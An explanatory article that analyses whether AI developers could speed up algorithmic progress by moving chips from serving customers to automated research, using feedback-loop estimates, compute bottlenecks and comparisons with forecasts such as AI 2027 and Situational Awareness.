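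The observed productivity gain is about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent. Studies from early 2025 hadn't clearly shown any gain, but Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, 9% a point gives that fourfold increase, while 15% would have given more than a ninefold one. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough", though they appear to be strengthening.

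Better data could easily change that conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three. With the same growth in research inputs, that estimate would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% observed. But they think the fourfold gain behind the 9% is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points is only about 4% per point. In a note for METR (2026), two of the same researchers call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

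An average since early 2025 may also hide a recent increase. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The next few points on the index could therefore matter more than the last 16.

### What a larger fleet changes

The size of the fleet doesn't appear in the formula for r. Moving the serving fleet to research adds researchers at the start but doesn't change how much harder each improvement is than the last.

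If the switch doubles the number of automated researchers, with no penalty for working in parallel, every round in the first table takes half as long. At an r of 1.2, the first five rounds take 12 months instead of 24. At an r of 0.8, they take 22 months instead of 44, but each round is still longer than the one before. After four rounds, the pace has fallen back to one doubling every six months, the same as before the switch.

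A gain that fades could still be very large. By the time it faded, software would be 16 times as efficient, a level reached about 16 months after the switch instead of 32. If the switch instead gave the developer eight times as many researchers, then at an r of 0.8 the pace would not return to its starting point until efficiency had doubled 12 times, or risen about 4,000-fold. Progress might reach the limits of what better software can do before the slowdown mattered much.

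Even a temporary switch could matter more as time passed if r were above 1. A doubled workforce would do six months of research in three, so the developer would be three months ahead when it resumed service. The lead would stay at three months, but the resulting gap in software would grow. In the table's case with r at 2, three months of progress is half a doubling of efficiency at the start and more than two doublings by the fifth round.

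All of this assumes that researchers never run short of compute for experiments. Davidson called limited compute "the strongest objection" to a software explosion, according to Transformer. To account for this limit, let e be the percentage by which research grows when labour grows by 1% and experiment compute stays fixed. Progress then accelerates only if r × e is above 1. If labour and compute have equal weight, e starts at 0.5, so even the highest central estimate of r, 1.89, puts r × e at only 0.95.

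Unlike r, e can change when the developer takes the serving fleet. Take the earlier example of eight times as many automated researchers with no extra experiments, and set r at 1.5. Before the switch, r × e is 0.75. What happens next depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute:

| σ | e after the switch | r × e after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
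| 2 | 0.74 | 1.11 |

The switch raises the product above 1 only if labour can easily replace experiments. Even then, the product would have passed 1 without the switch, because two more doublings of efficiency would have made the developer's workforce large enough. If labour and experiments are complements, adding researchers weakens the feedback. If the developer divides the freed chips between researchers and experiments in the existing proportions, e stays the same.

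Experiments that needed less compute would raise e towards 1. But if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an explosion.

Training compute could also be a limit. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic advances help mainly at large scale. In the most extreme case they consider, better algorithms stop improving a model once they get ahead of the compute available to train it. Chips used to serve customers would do little to remove that limit if they lack the network needed for a large training run.

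### Fewer customers, fewer chips

A developer that drops its customers also loses revenue that would have paid for its next chips. If its compute then grows h-fold a year instead of g-fold, its lead in R&D compute lasts for ln(M)/ln(g/h) years, where M is the factor by which the switch multiplied its R&D compute. If M is 2, a slowdown from fourfold to threefold growth would erase the lead in about 2.4 years, and a slowdown to twofold growth would erase it in one year. If M is 1.4, those times fall to about 14 months and six months. Once the lead is gone, the developer would have less research compute than if it had kept its customers.

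The slowdown probably wouldn't start at once, because chips already on order would keep arriving. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers' budgets depend largely on what investors expect, not on current revenue. A developer whose research was visibly succeeding might keep raising money, while one with no visible progress after a year would have lost its customers and its best argument to investors.

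### Does progress need wide use?

Customers also give models practice. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automated AI research won't quickly produce systems that are better than people at everything, because models become good at the tasks they can practise. Programmers have left vast amounts of finished code online, but most other work leaves only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games.

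Reed argues that better learning algorithms wouldn't solve this if the necessary examples don't exist. With simulated practice, a developer may be unable to tell whether success in the simulation means success outside it. Even in programming, project maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark. Some information, such as which product people will buy, doesn't exist until they choose. Transformer reports similar doubts from Erdil and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who both expect the need for real-world data to limit the speed of progress.

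Reed argues this without measuring it, and admits that part of the argument is a guess. Also, customers' use supplies training data only if they agree to share it. If variety matters more than volume, a developer could keep a small, diverse group of customers and get much of the feedback with a fraction of the chips. It would still miss the unusual problems that turn up only among millions of users.

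The argument is weakest for AI research. An automated researcher can change a training method, run the test and see whether the model improves, all inside the company. Davidson notes in the Transformer article that AI companies also control the most relevant training data, which are records of how their own staff do research. Reed accepts that code is an exception, so by his argument software research could accelerate while progress stays slow in other fields, such as biology, that depend on laboratory results that take time and money to get.

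Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. The acceleration could spread if automated researchers invented a system that learned new jobs from very few examples, because it could pick up the missing skills once people began using it. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a system in isolation, because they would need a wide range of real problems to tell which learning method worked best. A developer could collect many of these problems before withdrawing service, but it couldn't observe how people responded to a new model's answers until it let them use the model.

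## What do the scenario forecasts assume about serving compute?

The best-known scenario forecasts don't depend on a company suddenly cutting off its customers. In the most detailed of them, *AI 2027*, the leading company gives most of its new chips to research, but the number serving customers keeps growing until late 2027. Progress is fast mainly because the company has more chips and better automated researchers. Even if it had kept using the same share of its chips to serve customers, it could have run far more experiments than in 2026.

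### The split in *AI 2027*

Dean wrote the compute forecast behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). He modeled OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leading company, on OpenAI. The table shows how he divides the compute, and its last row multiplies the serving share by the size of the fleet.

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
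| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 27% | 22% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| Automated researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Average fleet (million H100e) | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
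| Serving customers (million H100e) | 0.08 | 0.30 | 1.12 | 1.40 | 1.71 | 2.16 | 1.95 |

Dean checked his estimate of the 2024 serving share against a tweet in which Altman said OpenAI generated 100 billion words a day. After allowing for growth later that year and for input text, he estimated about 2 trillion tokens a day, which roughly 75,000 H100s could process at 10% of their full speed. He expected the serving share to fall sharply in 2027, when the company would delay releasing its best models because they were so useful for its own research.

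Experiments get a much larger share of the company's fleet, the biggest increase of any use, because Dean expects a shortage of experiment compute to hold research back as AI systems take over research labour. The share for automated researchers levels off at 6% for the same reason. Their 1% in 2024 represents ordinary staff use of models, or about 16 minutes of model output per employee per day at a company of 1,000 people.

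Training's share of compute also falls. In 2027 the company starts no large pre-training run and keeps improving a model it trained in 2026. Dean expects the company to leave those training jobs largely as they are, partly because spreading them over more sites would make the model's weights easier to steal. New chips go mainly to research.

Dean assumes that a monitoring model checks half the tokens that customers' and researchers' models read and write, using a tenth as much compute per token. That should add 5% to the compute those models use, or about 1% of the fleet's compute in late 2027, but the table lists 4%. The 20% overhead that OpenAI reported in 2026 would give almost exactly 4%.

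Dean calls his estimates of chip production and ownership uncertain but informed. He is less confident in his estimate of how compute is split between uses, which he calls "a best guess not an informed forecast".

In the main text of its scenario, the research group AI Futures Project has the shift start in January 2027, when OpenBrain decides not to release its new model, Agent-2. OpenBrain cites the model's dangers, but it also wants to concentrate on internal research. But competition pushes the company back towards its customers. In July, after rivals release models nearly as good, it starts selling a cheaper version of its next model.

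### Where OpenBrain's research compute comes from

In Dean's forecast, the combined share of the company's compute used for experiments, automated researchers, synthetic data and monitoring rises by 35 percentage points between 2026 and the last quarter of 2027. Of those points, 20 come from training runs and 15 from serving customers.

If customers had kept their 28% share, they would have had 4.2 million H100e at the end of 2027 instead of 1.95 million. Nearly all of that difference is new compute that the company never allocates to customers. The company takes existing compute away from them only in the last quarter, when serving falls by about 0.2 million H100e, or a tenth.

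Compute not used to serve customers grows 4.5-fold over the same period, from 2.9 million to 13 million H100e. Fleet growth alone accounts for a factor of 3.75, and the drop in the share used for serving accounts for a further factor of 1.2.

If OpenBrain had kept 28% of its compute on serving customers and taken the chips for this from experiments, experiments would have had 20% of its compute in late 2027 instead of 35%. That is 3 million H100e, still more than 12 times as much as they had in 2026.

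Keeping customers' share of compute at 28% would only modestly reduce the speed-ups in *AI 2027*. The scenario measures these with a progress multiplier, which compares how fast algorithms improve with and without AI help, including the time spent waiting for experiments. Dean's average multipliers for the four quarters of 2027 are 4, 10, 50 and 2,000. In the third quarter, holding the customer share at 28% would cut experiment compute by 36%. Even if research slowed by the same percentage, the multiplier would fall only from 50 to 32.

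The rise in the research speed-up from 4 to 50 comes mostly from better researchers. In the scenario, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running in September 2027, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person and better at AI research than any human. A shortage of experiment compute already limits them to a 50-fold speed-up. Doubts that such researchers could exist by 2027, or that they could get so much out of each experiment, are much stronger objections to the scenario than the share of compute it assigns to serving customers.

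Overall AI progress speeds up by less than the multiplier, and the speedup may be brief. In June, algorithms improve ten times as fast as they would without AI, but overall progress is about five times as fast because compute grows at its usual rate. The AI Futures Project also notes that if people would have reached the limits of an approach after five to ten years of research, research at 100 times the speed would reach them in 18 to 37 days.

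### How the forecast compares with events

Dean made these estimates in April 2025, so some can now be compared with what happened.

| Quantity | Dean's figure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Serving share, 2025 | 30% | OpenAI about 50%, Anthropic about 40% |
| Serving share, 2026 | 28% | Anthropic at most 27% to 34% in the first half |
| Average fleet, 2025 | 1 million H100e | OpenAI grew from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million |
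| Compute spending, 2025 | $12.5 billion | OpenAI $16.3 billion |
| Compute spending, 2026 | $30 billion | OpenAI planned $50 billion |
| World AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 16 million working, 20 million sold |
| Leading company's revenue, 2026 | $45 billion | Anthropic $33.2 billion in nine months |

Dean's hardware forecast was good. He expected OpenAI's fleet to average roughly a million H100e in 2025, and Epoch AI's estimates for the start and end of that year imply that it did. His figure for the world total lies between Epoch AI's estimates of chips in operation and chips sold.

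Dean's forecast of the 2025 serving share was badly wrong for OpenAI, the company he had in mind. He expected the share to fall slightly, but it rose to about half. For 2026, the figures in Tom's Hardware's analysis of Anthropic's prospectus are close to his forecast of 28%. Anthropic's share was at most 44% to 49% a year earlier, and it fell much faster than he forecast.

Anthropic's fall doesn't confirm Dean's explanation, because he expected companies to hold back their best models. Anthropic instead sold its models as fast as its chips allowed and still had customers waiting. OpenAI's split for 2026 would be a better test, but the company hasn't published it.

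Epoch AI's evidence on OpenAI suggests that experiments already used much more of the fleet than Dean's 5% for 2025. If so, part of the rise to 35% would be a correction to a low starting estimate rather than a real increase.

The forecast depends on customers to pay for the research. Dean forecasts that in 2027 the company will earn $140 billion and spend $100 billion to $120 billion on compute, depending on which of his tables you use. If it dropped its customers, it would have to raise that money from investors every year.

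The forecast of so much revenue from a shrinking share of the chips looked optimistic in early 2025, when Anthropic earned about $1 for each dollar it spent on serving, including serving free users. Dean's figures imply about $5.40 per dollar in 2026 and $7 in 2027. Anthropic earned at least $5.40 per dollar in the first half of 2026, so this part of the forecast has held up well. The high return makes it easier to fund research from a small serving fleet, but it also means the company loses more revenue with each further chip it takes from customers.

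### What other forecasts assume

*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, relies more directly on the inference fleet. Aschenbrenner expected the fleets of about 2027 to be large enough to run automated researchers equal to perhaps 100 million people. He thought these researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, about a tenfold speed-up. He expected a far smaller speed-up than the size of the workforce might suggest because he assumed that compute for experiments would be limited.

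The projected workforce of 100 million depends on using a large part of the fleet for research, but the tenfold speed-up depends on this much less. If experiments are the main limit, a workforce a tenth of that size might produce almost the same speed-up, and a company could run it on a small share of its chips while still serving customers.

Davidson's earlier model, in a report for Open Philanthropy, deals mainly with training. He asks how long AI would take to go from readily doing 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them. His best guess is that this requires 10,000 times as much effective compute, a measure that combines the amount of computation with the quality of the algorithms. With investment and automation increasing, the median simulation takes three years. According to Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected significantly superhuman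 AI within another year.

Using serving chips for training would make little difference to that result. A 10,000-fold increase is four factors of ten, and a developer that doubled its largest training run with chips taken from customers would cover 0.3 of them. At the model's median pace, that would save less than three months, even if all the chips were suitable for training. The computation needed to run the finished AI barely matters either. With the model's default settings, training the AI takes about 10<sup>13</sup> times as much computation as running one copy for a working year.

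The AI Futures Project replaced the modelling behind *AI 2027* with its AI Futures Model around the start of 2026. The newer model divides compute in fixed percentages between training, experiments and automated coders, so its predictions don't include a sudden shift of compute away from customers. It treats labour and experiment compute as slight complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. It also assumes diminishing returns to both. Multiplying the number of coders by x multiplies their useful output by only x<sup>0.5</sup>, and multiplying experiment compute by x multiplies its effect by only x<sup>0.65</sup>.

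Those values allow a rough estimate of what a reallocation would do. Dividing Dean's 2026 serving share between automated researchers and experiments would give each 3.8 times as much compute. In the AI Futures Model, with that increase in both inputs, the company would complete experiments 1.9 to 2.4 times as fast. The speed of progress after that depends more on research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running.

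In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They attributed the change to new results from METR's tests, a faster trend in those tests and the quality of Claude Opus 4.6, none of which concerns how companies divide their chips.

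In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to predict the same milestone. One extrapolates how much faster engineers work with AI, and the other uses AI companies' revenue. The predicted dates became slightly earlier. Revenue would be misleading if a developer began moving chips from customers to research, because its sales could level off while its models improved quickly.

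In a follow-up scenario, the decision depends on how close rivals are. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it, whereas in *AI 2027* the others are three to nine months behind. In mid-2027, some executives argue that serving their most expensive models would waste compute that internal research could use. Others reply that the first company to release its new agents will attract the revenue and investment it needs to keep building data centres. The second group wins, and the companies release their agents.

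Later in that story, the President orders the sale of most of OpenBrain's compute to a rival. The rival then runs more than 300,000 automated researchers. It also uses 20% of its compute to keep its AI safe and under control, so some of the transferred capacity doesn't speed up research.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model available through Epoch AI, calculates how compute is divided between training and inference instead of assuming a split. It covers the whole economy, where inference does useful work and more training leads to more capable AI later. Its results depend on the user's assumptions about technology and investment. It is better suited to studying how society might divide its chips than to predicting what one company would do during an AI race.

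| Forecast | What triggers a shift | What moves | How fast | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's takeoff model | Rising investment and automation | Effective compute for the largest training run grows 10,000-fold | Three years at the median | AI goes from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
| *Situational Awareness* | Automated researchers | Inference chips run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million people | From about 2027 | Algorithms improve about ten times as fast |
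| *AI 2027*, with Dean's forecast | Models that speed up research, held back from release | Serving falls from 28% to 13% of compute | During 2027 | Multiplier of 4 early in the year, 50 by the third quarter |
| *GATE* | Calculated by the model | Compute for training and for inference | Varies with the assumptions | Varies with the assumptions |
| AI Futures Model | None | Fixed shares for training, experiments and coders | No shift | Superintelligence 1.5 to 2 years after automated coding, by two developers' own medians |
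| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | A government order, after companies choose to keep serving | Most of one company's compute, to a rival | November 2027 | More than 300,000 automated researchers at the rival |

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026) recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It doesn't belong in the table because it describes what its authors think should happen, not what they expect companies to do with their chips.

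### Objections to the assumed split

Some critics doubt that companies can move compute so freely. Before *AI 2027* appeared, the compute researcher Lennart Heim claimed in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about technology and China, that research and deployment compete for the same chips. A reader objected that leading developers don't shift compute between research and inference so easily, because each research team has its own allocation.

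The reader was anonymous and gave no figures, and later evidence mostly favours Heim. Anthropic manages its compute as one pool, and OpenAI borrowed research capacity when its image generator became popular. The objection also applies less to Dean's forecast than to a sudden withdrawal of compute from customers, because the company in it mostly allocates new chips that no team has claimed yet.

Commercial pressure is a more serious problem. Dean expected the serving share to start falling steeply when internal models became very useful for research. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both used their models heavily for research but kept selling them. The follow-up scenario to *AI 2027*, from the same group, partly accepts this point, since its boards choose revenue. Dean would answer that serving grows more than 20-fold between 2024 and 2027, roughly in line with revenue, so the company in his scenario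 never gives up its business.

Dean's forecast also depends on the leading company winning a growing share of the world's chips. He expects world AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share to grow by half each year, so the company's compute grows about 3.4-fold a year. If the share stopped growing, the company's compute would double every ten months instead of every seven, and the company would gain more from taking chips away from customers. So far the share has grown at least as fast as he expected. OpenAI had about 11% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, while he had assumed 9% around that time.

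The AI Futures Project's forecasts have accounted for the objection about scarce experiments from the start, through the 6% limit on automated researchers. Critics of its newer model have questioned the assumption that superhuman researchers would face the same limits as people. The model's values for experiments come from judgements about human researchers given ten times the compute or unlimited help. Much better researchers might design experiments that use less compute, or duplicate less of one another's work. One of the model's developers agreed that it should ideally use a different penalty for AI systems working in parallel. If that penalty were smaller, extra copies would be more useful, and so would the serving chips that could run them.

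Critics have also questioned the date in AI 2027's title. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but that their median dates were somewhat later. If automated researchers arrived in 2030 instead, a developer would probably have many more chips, but it would still have to choose between selling the researchers' work and using it for its own research.
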